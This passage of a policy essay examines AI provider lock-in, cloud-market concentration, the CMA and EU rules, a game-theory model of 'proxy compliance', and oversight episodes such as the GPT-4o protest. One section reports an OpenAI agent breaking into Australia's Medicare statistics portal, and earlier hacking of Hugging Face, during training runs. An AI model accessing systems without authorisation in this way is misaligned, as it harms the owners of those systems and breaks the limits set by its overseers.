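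In Menlo's 2024 survey, quoted by Willison (2024), 46 per cent of organisations cited security and safety as a reason for moving to a new model, slightly more than cited price or performance. "Security and safety" may largely mean protecting company data, but the result suggests that some customers would leave a provider for reasons other than price.

### Does using several providers make it easy to leave?

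Many large firms use more than one provider. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in which 81 per cent of enterprises used three or more model families "in testing or production", up from 68 per cent less than a year earlier. A chart in Messer's article gives the same figures but describes the enterprises as "running" three or more families, which is a stronger claim because the survey also counted testing.

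In the same survey, 44 per cent of companies used Anthropic's models in production and just over 63 per cent used them in production or testing, so about three in ten of the companies with Anthropic's models were only testing them. A company could count as using three model families if it ran all its business on one and had a few engineers testing two others.

The survey covered 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. They were not a random sample, and a16z warns that they may over-represent companies that are advanced in AI. Even with random samples of 100 in both years, the 13-point rise would be only slightly larger than the margin of error. a16z also invests in OpenAI.

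Demirer and colleagues measured use directly and found less diversification. The share of firms using several models rose from about 25 per cent in mid-2023 to 50 per cent in mid-2025, but at most of those firms one model still accounted for more than 90 per cent of use. They interpret this pattern as experimentation. They counted models rather than providers, so a firm using two OpenAI models would be in the multi-model group. On the other hand, Azure did not sell Anthropic's models during the period studied, so the Azure records they used would miss a customer's use of Claude elsewhere.

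A firm that relies heavily on three providers may still be unable to move a particular system from one to another. A bank might use Claude to write code, an OpenAI model to answer customers and Gemini to search documents. If OpenAI changed how its model handles complaints, the bank would still have to rebuild and retest its customer service system. Wang and colleagues found that the leading provider varied by type of work, and said this was why most enterprises use several. They also wrote that switching costs were rising and that many OpenAI customers kept older models because they "work well enough". In its previous survey, a16z (2025) found that 67 per cent of OpenAI's enterprise users had models behind the frontier in production, compared with 27 per cent of Anthropic's.

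Having contracts with several providers makes it easier to leave one. The bank's lawyers have already agreed terms with the other providers, its security team has probably reviewed them, and some of its staff know their models. Wang and colleagues report that large enterprises have also moved away from fine-tuning towards writing prompts and sending different tasks to different models. This should leave them with less to rebuild. But to know whether it could move its customer service system, the bank would have to run that system on another model and record how long the change took, what it cost and how many more mistakes the system made. The makers of Cursor, a coding tool that combines models from several developers, are in a better position because they have to do this work as part of their business.

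### Consumers and public bodies

An individual can usually switch chatbots more easily than a company can rebuild an application. In a survey of 170 active users for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 82.4 per cent used at least two AI assistants and 52.9 per cent used three or more. The respondents were unusually interested in technology, so ordinary users may be more attached to one product.

An assistant's memory can make even consumers reluctant to switch. One participant interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) kept using Gemini for personal hobbies because its memory already included their passion for birds, and teaching another model would have taken too much effort. Others went back and forth between services, and one used Gemini to look for evidence for ChatGPT's answers. People can be attached to one assistant for one purpose and willing to use another for the rest. For most of them,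 leaving would be inconvenient rather than expensive.

Public bodies probably have more trouble switching providers than other customers do. An agency may need a new procurement process and a new security review before it can switch, and it cannot suspend benefit payments while it tests a replacement. The best evidence about government buyers is old. Farrell and Klemperer describe a 1993 study in which the economist Shane Greenstein examined US federal purchases of mainframe computers during the 1970s. Agencies tended to buy from a vendor they already used, even after Greenstein accounted for other reasons that vendor might have suited them. He suggested that switching costs gave existing suppliers an important advantage.

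An agency that uses a frontier model through an API can stay with the same provider and still find that the model has changed, whereas an agency that stayed with its mainframe supplier could at least keep running the machine and software it already had.

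## What cloud computing shows about concentration and switching

Amazon began renting out computing power over the internet in 2006, so the cloud market has a much longer record than the market for frontier models. In both markets, customers send their work to machines they do not own. In July 2025, the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), published the results of a long investigation of the cloud market.

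The CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (2025) covers infrastructure services, which supply raw processing, storage and networking, and platform services, which add tools for building and running applications. In 2024 Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had between 30 and 40 per cent of infrastructure sales in the UK and the European Economic Area. Google was third, with between 5 and 10 per cent. These shares imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 30² + 30² + 5² = 1,825, just above the US threshold for high concentration. Platform services were less concentrated, but the smaller platform companies depend on infrastructure from firms like Microsoft, AWS and Google.

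Fewer than 1 per cent of cloud customers switched provider each year, while 11 per cent of customers in Menlo's survey switched model vendor, though the two figures are not strictly comparable. Big customers often used more than one cloud but spent most of their money with one provider. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern for models.

Customers may also stay because they are satisfied, and they told the CMA that they valued the quality of these services. But the CMA had other evidence of weak competition. Microsoft and AWS had earned well above their cost of capital for years, and data on new customers suggested that their lead would last. The CMA did not estimate how much customers were actually overcharged, but it calculated that prices 5 per cent too high would cost UK customers about £500 million of the £10.5 billion they spent in 2024.

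### Why customers stay

Cloud companies have traditionally charged customers an "egress fee" to move data out. The CMA called these fees a key barrier to leaving, especially for small customers and for those who store a lot of data relative to what else they buy. The fees also discourage customers from using two clouds together, because they may have to pay whenever data moves between the two.

In *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, Hogg and Bulla (2026) argue that egress fees hardly matter. They cite a report for the European Commission that put the one-off cost of transferring data at less than 1 per cent of a customer's yearly cloud bill. A firm that spends £1 million a year would pay under £10,000 for the transfer, but would probably spend far more on reorganising its data, running both systems during the move and paying for duplicate software licences.

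AWS, Microsoft and Google began waiving the fee for departing customers in 2024, and Hogg and Bulla say this changed little. But the waiver was a poor test because, by their own account, customers had to leave the cloud completely and quickly to qualify, while most move slowly and take only some of their data. Google allowed 60 days, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. The 1 per cent figure may also be misleading for the customers the CMA was most worried about. A film archive that stores a lot of data but does little computing would pay a much larger share of its bill to leave.

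The technical barriers are probably more important for most customers. Each cloud has its own features and interfaces, and a customer's software has to fit them. For example, each has its own system for controlling which employees and programs can open which files. A company that moves must rewrite those permissions and check that it hasn't locked out its staff or given outsiders access. The CMA also found that staff skills do not transfer well and that delays in sending data between clouds discourage customers from using several together.

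Microsoft has another advantage because it sells software that many organisations can't or won't give up, including Windows Server and the database SQL Server. The CMA found that AWS and Google sometimes paid Microsoft more for this software than Microsoft charged some of its own cloud customers. For example, a customer might pay £80 for the software on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, while AWS has to pay Microsoft £100 for it. If AWS passed on the full £100, it would have to charge £20 less than Azure for the rest of its service to match Azure's total price. In most cases, customers also couldn't use licences they already owned on AWS or Google.

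AI models could become part of the same kind of bundle. Hogg and Bulla warn that cloud companies might offer marketplace discounts on models or exclusive or priority access to them. They welcome OpenAI's expansion beyond Azure as a move away from such bundling.

The CMA found that discounts for customers who commit to a certain level of spending did not harm competition in their current form, because rivals could profitably compete against them. It reached a similar view of the free credits that cloud companies give to customers, though it said larger credits might cause harm in future.

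### The remedy in the UK

The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board prioritise investigating whether to give Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status" in cloud services. This legal status lets the CMA impose rules of conduct on a particular company. The group believed that no other remedy could deal with all the problems it had found.

In March 2026, the board declined to prioritise the investigations the group had recommended, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. Instead, it accepted voluntary steps from the two companies, set out in the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Both agreed to drop egress fees for UK customers who switch even one service, and to give them at least 180 days to switch. They also agreed to lower the fees for using several clouds together and to connect their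 data centres directly to each other's and to Google's. The board acknowledged that the effect on customers' choice "remains to be seen".

The board saw no material progress on Microsoft's software licences. Partly for that reason, it ordered a separate investigation of Microsoft's business software, which began in May.

In October the CMA checked on progress. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that both companies had dropped the switching fees and connected their data centres to rivals', starting with Google's. The CMA still wanted customers to be able to manage logins and access across clouds more easily, and to move systems without extra hurdles. In November it asked cloud developers for evidence on access management and Kubernetes, a widely used tool for running applications (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). It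 plans another update in spring 2027 and, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026), may still open a full investigation.

The CMA also proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software, which would allow the CMA to act on the licences. Microsoft disagrees and says its products are open and interoperable. The deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

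In October 2023, the communications regulator, Ofcom, asked the CMA to investigate the cloud market. Three years later, UK customers can leave a provider more cheaply, but the CMA has imposed no binding rules on either company's cloud business. Voluntary steps appealed to the board partly because they are quicker to arrange. But if a company went back on them, the CMA would have to begin the formal process it has put off.

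### The European Union's rules

The EU put its switching rules into law. Its Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025 and gives cloud customers a right to leave on a fixed timetable:

- **Notice:** The contract can require at most two months' notice.
- **Transfer:** The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the switch. It can take up to seven months if it justifies why 30 days is technically unfeasible.
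- **Retrieval:** The customer has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.
- **Charges:** The provider may charge no more than the switch costs it, and from 12 January 2027 it may charge nothing for switching.

A provider can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. It can also recover the cost of transferring data for a customer who keeps using two clouds together.

The technical duties depend on the type of service. An infrastructure provider must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the new service. Providers of platforms and finished software must offer open interfaces and let customers export their data in a machine-readable format. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing many of the switching rules for custom-made services and smaller providers under older contracts.

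That month the Commission also opened investigations into whether AWS and Azure should be "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on very large platforms. It opened a third into whether the Act's rules were suitable for cloud services.

In June 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that AWS and Azure were gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. Neither met the Act's numerical criteria, but they were the two largest cloud providers in the EU, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Telecompaper's *Microsoft, AWS named gatekeepers under EU competition law* explains that designation would let the Commission require them to unbundle their services and make those services interoperable. On 2 October, Stan's *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (2026) cited a Bloomberg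 report that the decision was in draft and that the Commission planned to issue it in November.

The numerical criteria include a minimum number of users, which suits a social network. But a company that supplies other businesses can be indispensable to millions of people who never open an account with it. A law that counted only direct users could also fail to cover a model provider that sold mainly through an API.

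### How one fault spread

An AWS outage on 20 October 2025 shows how people can depend on a supplier they did not choose. In its published account, Amazon traced the outage to the system that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database service, in northern Virginia. Software has to look up an address before it can connect to the database.

One program regularly made new plans for these addresses, and several copies of a second program applied them. That morning, one copy was running unusually slowly and still had an old plan. A faster copy applied a newer plan and began deleting outdated ones. The slow copy then replaced the newer plan with its old one, which the faster copy then deleted. This left the database with no listed address, and the automatic system could not repair the error.

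From 7:48 a.m. UK time, software that looked up the address got no usable answer. Engineers restored the address at about 10:25, but by then the fault had spread to Amazon's system for starting new virtual servers, which used the same database to keep track of its machines. When the database came back, the backlog of work overloaded that system, and engineers had to restart parts of it. Customers had trouble starting new servers until the evening.

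Companies that had built products on these services had problems too. Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and the AI search company Perplexity had outages, customers of Lloyds Bank and Halifax had trouble reaching their accounts, and the UK tax authority's website was disrupted.

Customers who had kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. Anyone who started looking for an alternative that morning was too late. The Data Act's right to leave a provider within months would not have helped them, since it is meant for planned moves.

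### How financial regulators treat critical suppliers

Financial regulators have long worried about many banks relying on the same technology company. Even if each bank chose sensibly, a failure at that company could disrupt them all at once.

A 2023 UK law allows the Treasury to designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The financial regulators' rules, published in November 2024, require these suppliers to test their resilience and report serious incidents. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) reports that, as of July 2026, commentators still only expected the Treasury's designations to include major cloud and AI providers.

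The EU has gone further under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. In November 2025, European supervisors published their first list of critical technology suppliers. The 19 companies included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which host many frontier models, but not the model developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Listing lets supervisors demand information from these companies, inspect their premises and recommend changes. As a last resort, national authorities can require banks to stop using a supplier.

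Shelby wants financial firms and regulators to treat the providers of frontier models as they treat other critical suppliers. Most AI rules cover whether a system is safe, fair and well documented, while resilience rules cover whether a bank's service can continue when the system fails. A bank could comply with the AI rules and still be unable to operate without its model provider.

Shelby proposes that firms list the AI systems behind each important service and classify them by how critical and how replaceable they are. A system is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt an alternative in acceptable time, "degradable" if the service can continue in a reduced form without it, and "irreducible" if there is no workable fallback. A bank's chat assistant is degradable as long as the contact centre has enough staff to take over. If the bank cuts those staff to save money, it may lose its fallback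 without changing any software. Shelby would also have firms add up their uses of each provider, because a provider behind ten minor systems may be critical even if none of those systems is.

Shelby also points out that AI can fail without an outage. If a provider changes a model for the worse, the model still answers promptly and in the right format, so ordinary monitoring shows a healthy service. He recommends setting limits on errors as well as downtime, and regularly checking the model's answers to test questions. He concedes that this is harder when a firm uses a model through an API, because the firm can't see how the model works and the provider may change the version without notice.

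His framework is a proposal with invented examples, and it does not show how well banks could apply it. Still, the case for including model providers is strong, because the existing rules cover dependence rather than any particular technology. Including them would give the public only part of the oversight it lacks. For instance, a financial regulator could press a provider to give more notice before withdrawing a model, but it would have much less reason to object to a new refusal policy that was bad for other users and caused the banks no trouble.

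### How far the comparison holds

Cloud concentration directly affects the model market because model providers rent computing power from cloud companies and have sold them large stakes. After OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit company. By then, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which Google also partly owned.

A customer with two model providers may therefore still depend on one cloud. Suppose a hospital uses an Anthropic model through AWS and has an OpenAI model as its backup, also through AWS. The backup will help if Anthropic withdraws its model, but an AWS failure could disable both. The hospital would be safer if it could also reach one of the models through another cloud. This risk could shrink as more companies sell cloud services. Hogg and Bulla note that specialised AI clouds now supply the frontier laboratories,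 and that Meta and SpaceX have begun selling cloud services.

Leaving a model provider may be easier than leaving a cloud provider, though. A company with a petabyte of stored data (a million gigabytes) would need more than nine days to move it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, even if nothing went wrong. A typical request to a model contains only text and perhaps a few files, and a company that has already prepared its software for a second provider can send its next request there within seconds.

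A company that switches AI models has to test the new model's answers, whereas after moving a database it can check that every record arrived unchanged. Moving is therefore the harder part of leaving a cloud provider, but when a company replaces a model, it may be harder to tell whether the new one is good enough.

The difference shrinks when a model provider also stores a customer's files, the memory of its assistants and the records of what its agents have done. The customer must then move data as well as redirect requests, and faces some of the same problems with formats and permissions as in the cloud. AI may also make clouds easier to leave. The CMA expects coding agents to do some of the engineering work that now discourages customers from switching.

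## How lock-in can weaken oversight of alignment decisions

Customers who are locked in to a provider can still complain. According to the argument's fourth premise, complaining does not help them much, because users and governments monitor a provider less and get less from it when they cannot leave.

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when a product or an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can stay and press for improvement, which he called voice. A company loses money when customers leave, but they may never explain why. It can learn exactly what is wrong from customers who complain, but it may ignore them. A company has more reason to listen to a customer who might leave, so lock-in can weaken voice as well as exit.

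But exit can also weaken voice. One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railways, which gave poor service despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to fight for better trains were those who cared most about service, and they had already moved their goods to the roads. Research on social media supports this view. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) explains that collective protest is more likely when users find it costly to leave and have few good channels for complaint. Locked-in users may therefore complain more than users who can leave easily. Lock-in could still weaken oversight if providers have less reason to act on those complaints.

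### A game between a provider and a deployer

Burnat and Davidson's *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* treats the premise as a problem in game theory. One provider sells an AI system to one deployer, and a regulator can penalise the provider if the system causes harm. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider chooses how auditable the system will be and how much effort to put into preventing harm. Auditability (t) covers things like documentation, test results and access for outsiders. Burnat and Davidson call the effort to prevent harm "mitigation" (e).
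2. The deployer sees both choices and decides whether to adopt the system. If it does, it builds the system into its work, which creates a switching cost (s). It also chooses how closely to monitor the system (m).
3. The system either causes harm or does not. If it does, and someone has usable evidence, the regulator penalises the provider.

The regulator makes no choices of its own, because the size of the penalty and the regulator's powers are constants.

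Evidence is more likely if the system is more auditable or the deployer monitors it more closely. In the worked example, the probability of evidence is 1 − exp(−t − m), where t is auditability and m is monitoring. With auditability at 0.2 and no monitoring, the probability is 18 per cent.

The deployer loses money when the system causes harm but can recover some of it if there is evidence. Let δ be the share it could recover if switching were free. With a switching cost of s, the share falls to

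δ / (1 + s).

Here s measures relative difficulty, not money. If δ is 1, the deployer recovers everything when s is 0, half when s is 1 and a tenth when s is 9. Burnat and Davidson call the share recovered the deployer's effective recourse. It falls as s rises because a threat to leave is less believable when leaving is hard, so the provider has less reason to settle a complaint.

The deployer adds monitoring until the cost of a little more equals the extra money it expects to recover. A clinic that could recover $100,000 for a serious error it documented might well pay someone to look for errors. If lock-in cut that amount to $10,000, the work might not be worth the cost.

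The provider decides how much harm to prevent based partly on how closely it expects the deployer to monitor the system. Mitigation costs money but makes a penalty less likely. If the deployer will do little monitoring, a penalty is unlikely anyway, so the provider spends less on mitigation and the system causes more harm.

### Why the provider stops at the visible requirement

The deployer adopts the system only if its auditability reaches a fixed minimum. For example, a procurement rule might require a safety document and the results of some standard tests. Once the provider meets the minimum, further openness costs money, wins no more customers, and makes it easier for the regulator to find evidence against the provider. The provider therefore meets the minimum and goes no further.

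Burnat and Davidson use the term "proxy compliance" for cases where a provider meets the visible requirement but prevents less harm than would be best for society. If switching providers becomes harder, the provider's system becomes more dangerous while its paperwork stays just as good, so an official who checked only the paperwork would miss the change.

Real buyers can be more demanding than this assumes. Some organisations in Menlo's 2024 survey changed models partly for security and safety, and a provider might win such customers by being more open than the rules require. The assumption fits best where buyers treat safety as a formality.

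### Three worked settings

In Burnat and Davidson's example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the provider does nothing to prevent it. Each unit of mitigation lowers the probability by the same amount, so mitigation of 0.6 removes the harm completely, which is also the best outcome for society. The minimum auditability is 0.2. The example adds one more quantity, Δ, for the strength of independent audits that need neither the provider's permission nor the deployer's help. With the remaining constants set to 1, the two parties' choices satisfy

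m = (0.6 − e) × exp(−0.2 − m) / (1 + s)

e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m) / (1 + m) + Δ,

except that mitigation stops at 0.6, when there is no harm left to prevent.

| Setting | s | Δ | Monitoring | Mitigation | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High lock-in, no independent audit | 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Portability only | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Portability and independent audit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

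Portability lowers expected harm by about 27 per cent. The deployer monitors more than three times as much, but it started from almost nothing, so the probability of evidence rises only from 21 to 26 per cent. At the extremes of s, expected harm is about 0.42 if switching is impossible and about 0.21 if it is completely free. In this example, lock-in can double expected harm, but substantial harm remains without it.

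Independent audit has a much larger effect. An audit strength of about 0.42 is enough to bring expected harm to zero, however high the switching cost. The last bit of mitigation costs the provider 0.6 per unit, while the minimum auditability exposes it to a penalty of only 0.18, so audits have to make up the difference. Loosely, inspectors would have to raise the chance that the provider pays for a harm from 18 to 60 per cent, though Burnat and Davidson caution that this exposure is an index and need not be a literal probability. In the third setting, the audit is more than twice as strong as necessary, portability contributes nothing, and the deployer doesn't monitor at all because there is no harm left to find.

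The threshold for audit strength also depends on the penalty. If F is the size of the penalty relative to the one in the example, the threshold is 0.6/F − 0.18. Doubling the penalty lowers it to 0.12 and halving the penalty raises it to 1.02, so inspectors can achieve little if the resulting fines are trivial.

These figures are illustrative because Burnat and Davidson chose the constants to show how the mechanism works and did not estimate them from real companies. Their model is static and has only one provider, so it leaves out the damage that a scandal might do to later sales and the chance that a rival would offer something safer. They warn that audits can become a formality. An auditor who sees only what the provider selects, or who needs the provider's approval to publish, adds little to Δ.

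The extra monitoring that comes with portability takes time and money. Lower switching costs therefore benefit society only if the additional mitigation is worth more than the cost of the additional monitoring, as it easily is in the worked example.

### What the model assumes about deployers

In the model, deployers never leave their provider. Lock-in matters only because it reduces what the deployer can recover, and the provider earns the same from sales in all three settings. A real provider would also worry about losing customers, so the model may understate how much the threat of losing them restrains it.

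The model probably overstates how much lock-in discourages monitoring, though, because its deployer looks for errors only to recover money from the provider. A clinic that cannot replace its note-taking software still has a good reason to check the notes, because staff can correct a wrong dose before a patient takes it.

A deployer that relies heavily on a system may also have more to lose from its failures, because building the system more deeply into its work can raise both its switching cost and its losses. In the equations, monitoring depends on the deployer's share of the harm divided by 1 + s. Moving from s = 1 to s = 9 makes the divisor five times larger, so if the deployer's exposure to harm also grew fivefold, monitoring and mitigation would stay the same. This corresponds to Hirschman's captive customer who complains more.

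The deployer's interest may also differ from the public's, and making it easier to leave a provider does little for the public if the deployer has little at stake. The worked example assumes that the deployer bears all the harm, but in the benefits agency's case, claimants lose money from wrong answers. If a deployer bears only a tenth of the harm, with s at 1 and no independent audit, the equations give expected harm of 0.39. This is slightly worse than the 0.37 under high lock-in when the deployer bears all the harm.

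Some deployers would even use the freedom to switch providers against the public interest. A lender might want an assistant that presses people to take larger loans. If one provider trained its model to refuse, a lender that could switch easily could move to a provider that allowed it. The first provider would lose business because of an alignment decision that most people would probably support.

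In the model, the regulator also benefits automatically from whatever the deployer finds. A real company might keep its evidence private because the errors embarrass it too, or because it agreed to do so in a settlement.

Finally, the model assumes that everyone can recognise harm when it happens. If a provider trains its AI to refuse more medical questions, one group may see fewer dangerous answers and another may see sick people going without help. Monitoring can count the refusals, but people would still disagree about whether they were harmful.

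To test their predictions, Burnat and Davidson suggest comparing industries before and after a change in procurement rules, or studying whether deployers monitor more after an interoperability rule makes it easier to leave a provider. They also suggest checking whether independent access narrows the gap between the results providers report and those outsiders obtain. Such studies would test the premise directly. Three recent episodes give less direct evidence about what outsiders can learn, test, contest and change.

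### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another government institute. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

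OpenAI's security team found the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, after revelations that OpenAI's agents had hacked the technology company Hugging Face. The team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. It sent the message to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email.

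The agent retrieved non-public statistics, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach at the United Nations on 23 September and complained about the delay (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

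Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) describes OpenAI's alignment decision to train and test an agent without the safeguards it applies to public products. Australia's government did not learn of the breach from OpenAI for nearly three months. After receiving OpenAI's email, Services Australia could check part of the company's account of the breach, and its security team confirmed the weakness in the portal within five days. But these checks could not show how OpenAI had trained the agent or whether the agent had behaved this way elsewhere.

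The government was much better able to contest what OpenAI had done. It set up a task force, and a parliamentary inquiry questioned the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, on 6 October. Kwon said OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). He promised immediate notification in future, a review of agent tests going back to November 2025 and more monitoring during training. These were real changes, but OpenAI chose them itself, and the government had no new law to enforce them. The government now plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

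Secrecy explains the delay better than dependence does. The agent was an internal system that reached the portal from outside, so a government that had never bought anything from OpenAI could have suffered the same breach and waited just as long to hear about it. Making it easier to switch providers would not have helped.

Dependence might have influenced the government's response because, as Pearlman notes, the government wanted American AI companies to invest in Australia. This does not seem to have silenced it. Albanese criticised OpenAI at the United Nations, though he also praised the company for being constructive after the disclosure, and the government began considering tighter rules. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that his company would have reported such a breach within days. A rival can evidently put pressure on a provider by promising to do better, even when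 no customer is about to leave.

Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a reporting duty gives the provider another reason to prevent harm, and in their worked example an effective duty can replace an independent audit of the same strength. The duty's strength depends partly on how likely a report is to reach the regulator in a usable form. A report emailed to a public inbox could go unread, so governments would also have to decide who receives the reports and who acts on them.

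### Voluntary commitments to the White House

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included safety testing, protecting models from theft and sharing information about risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how well the public could tell whether the companies had kept them.

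The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators and looked for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently gave each company a 1 or a 0 on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion. The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple scored lowest with 13.

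A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and companies sometimes had good reason not to, since a detailed account of how they protect their models could help someone steal them. But the White House created no mechanism for monitoring the companies, so the public had no reliable way to tell whether they had kept their promises.

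The companies were most open about information that helps sell a product. All 16 described what their models could do, but only five met the standard for reporting safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. This behavior resembles that of the provider in Burnat and Davidson's game, which does what its buyers can see and require. Burnat and Davidson cite the study by Wang and colleagues as consistent with their theory, but it can't confirm the theory because Wang and colleagues measured disclosure and didn't separately measure how much harm each company prevented.

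Outsiders could learn something about how the companies had carried out their promises but could test very little of it themselves. Anyone could contest a company's record, and the published scores made this easier. But the commitments carried no penalties, so they gave nobody the power to require changes.

The main causes were secrecy and vague promises. One commitment, for example, was to "protecting children", with no explanation of what would count as success. The study did not measure switching costs, so it does not directly test dependence. Its results count against a simple version of the premise, that the companies with the most power over their customers disclose the least. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent.

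The forum's members also had advantages unrelated to lock-in. All six had signed in the first round, and the commitments suited them, as leading developers, better than they suited some other companies. They may also attract more scrutiny and have more staff to write reports. The companies people depend on most could therefore be the most open in the industry and still be less open than they would be if their customers could leave.

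### The protest over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT for most users. Many were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post, which Willison (2025) reproduced, that subscribers to the paid Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o and that the company would watch how much people used the old models when deciding how long to offer them.

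Lai analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work. Some users had named their assistant and believed that only GPT-4o could be that companion. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Moving the text of their old conversations to another provider would not have solved the problem for these users.

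Lai concludes that users protested because they did not think they could leave. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28 per cent made claims about users' rights, compared with 15 per cent of other posts. This fits the idea that users who cannot leave complain more, although the study found only an association, and the posts came from just 381 accounts.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the protest for eight months and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. A language model sorted the posts by subject. Only 2.3 per cent of the posts it could interpret were mainly about alternatives or ways to switch, while 28 per cent of those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o mentioned the lack of an equivalent. Both studies looked only at posts with the hashtag #keep4o, so they would miss most people who had quietly moved to another chatbot. They are better evidence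 of how users attached to GPT-4o protested than of how many ChatGPT users shared that attachment.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that several users announced they had cancelled their subscriptions in protest. OpenAI may have listened partly because some users were leaving as well as complaining. It could also satisfy them easily, by offering a model it had been running the week before.

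The users' victory lasted six months. In late January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The number of posts peaked around the retirement date, 13 February, but this time OpenAI did not give way. Loud protest from dependent users is therefore not enough by itself to change a provider's decision. OpenAI may have expected fewer cancellations because subscribers had had half a year to get used to other models, but Wu's data can't show whether that was the reason.

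Users had all four oversight abilities to some extent in August. They had little warning of the removal but learned of it at once, because the model disappeared from their menu. They could test whether GPT-5 was an adequate replacement, but they could not examine OpenAI's internal reasons for the change. They contested the decision publicly and got it partly reversed. In February they had more notice and could protest just as freely, but they could not get the decision changed.

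Secrecy explains little about either removal, since everyone could see what OpenAI had done. Dependence explains much of the protest's intensity, but here it made people monitor and complain more, contrary to the first half of the premise. The second half fits the evidence better, since OpenAI made a concession when the protest came with cancellations but none in response to the larger protest in February. Still, two episodes are too few to show that the threat of exit made the difference.

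Users found it harder to monitor a less visible change in September 2025, when OpenAI began moving some sensitive conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI had announced the system at the start of the month, and near the end the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the switch could happen mid-chat. Users had won back the option to select GPT-4o, but OpenAI could still have a different model answer.

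It is also unclear whether the protesters were acting for the public. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", so the company considered the attachment that users wanted to protect harmful. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety concern. But users who had built their work around GPT-4o had a practical complaint, and many who valued its companionship said it had helped them.

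*The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) suggests that regulators can effectively control a model's behaviour only before attachment to it becomes widespread. If so, dependence could weaken oversight because users would resist a correction that regulators wanted. Burnat and Davidson's game does not include this effect. OpenAI's decision in February shows that a determined company can still withdraw a model people love. An elected government might find it harder because it would need those people's votes.

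## Whether a few providers are safer than many

Many people who worry about AI risk would prefer fewer frontier developers. They argue that a few firms cost less to inspect, can more easily agree to be cautious, and feel less pressure to cut safety work to keep up with rivals. If they are right, the public could oversee a concentrated market better, even though its customers are locked in.

### The cost of inspection

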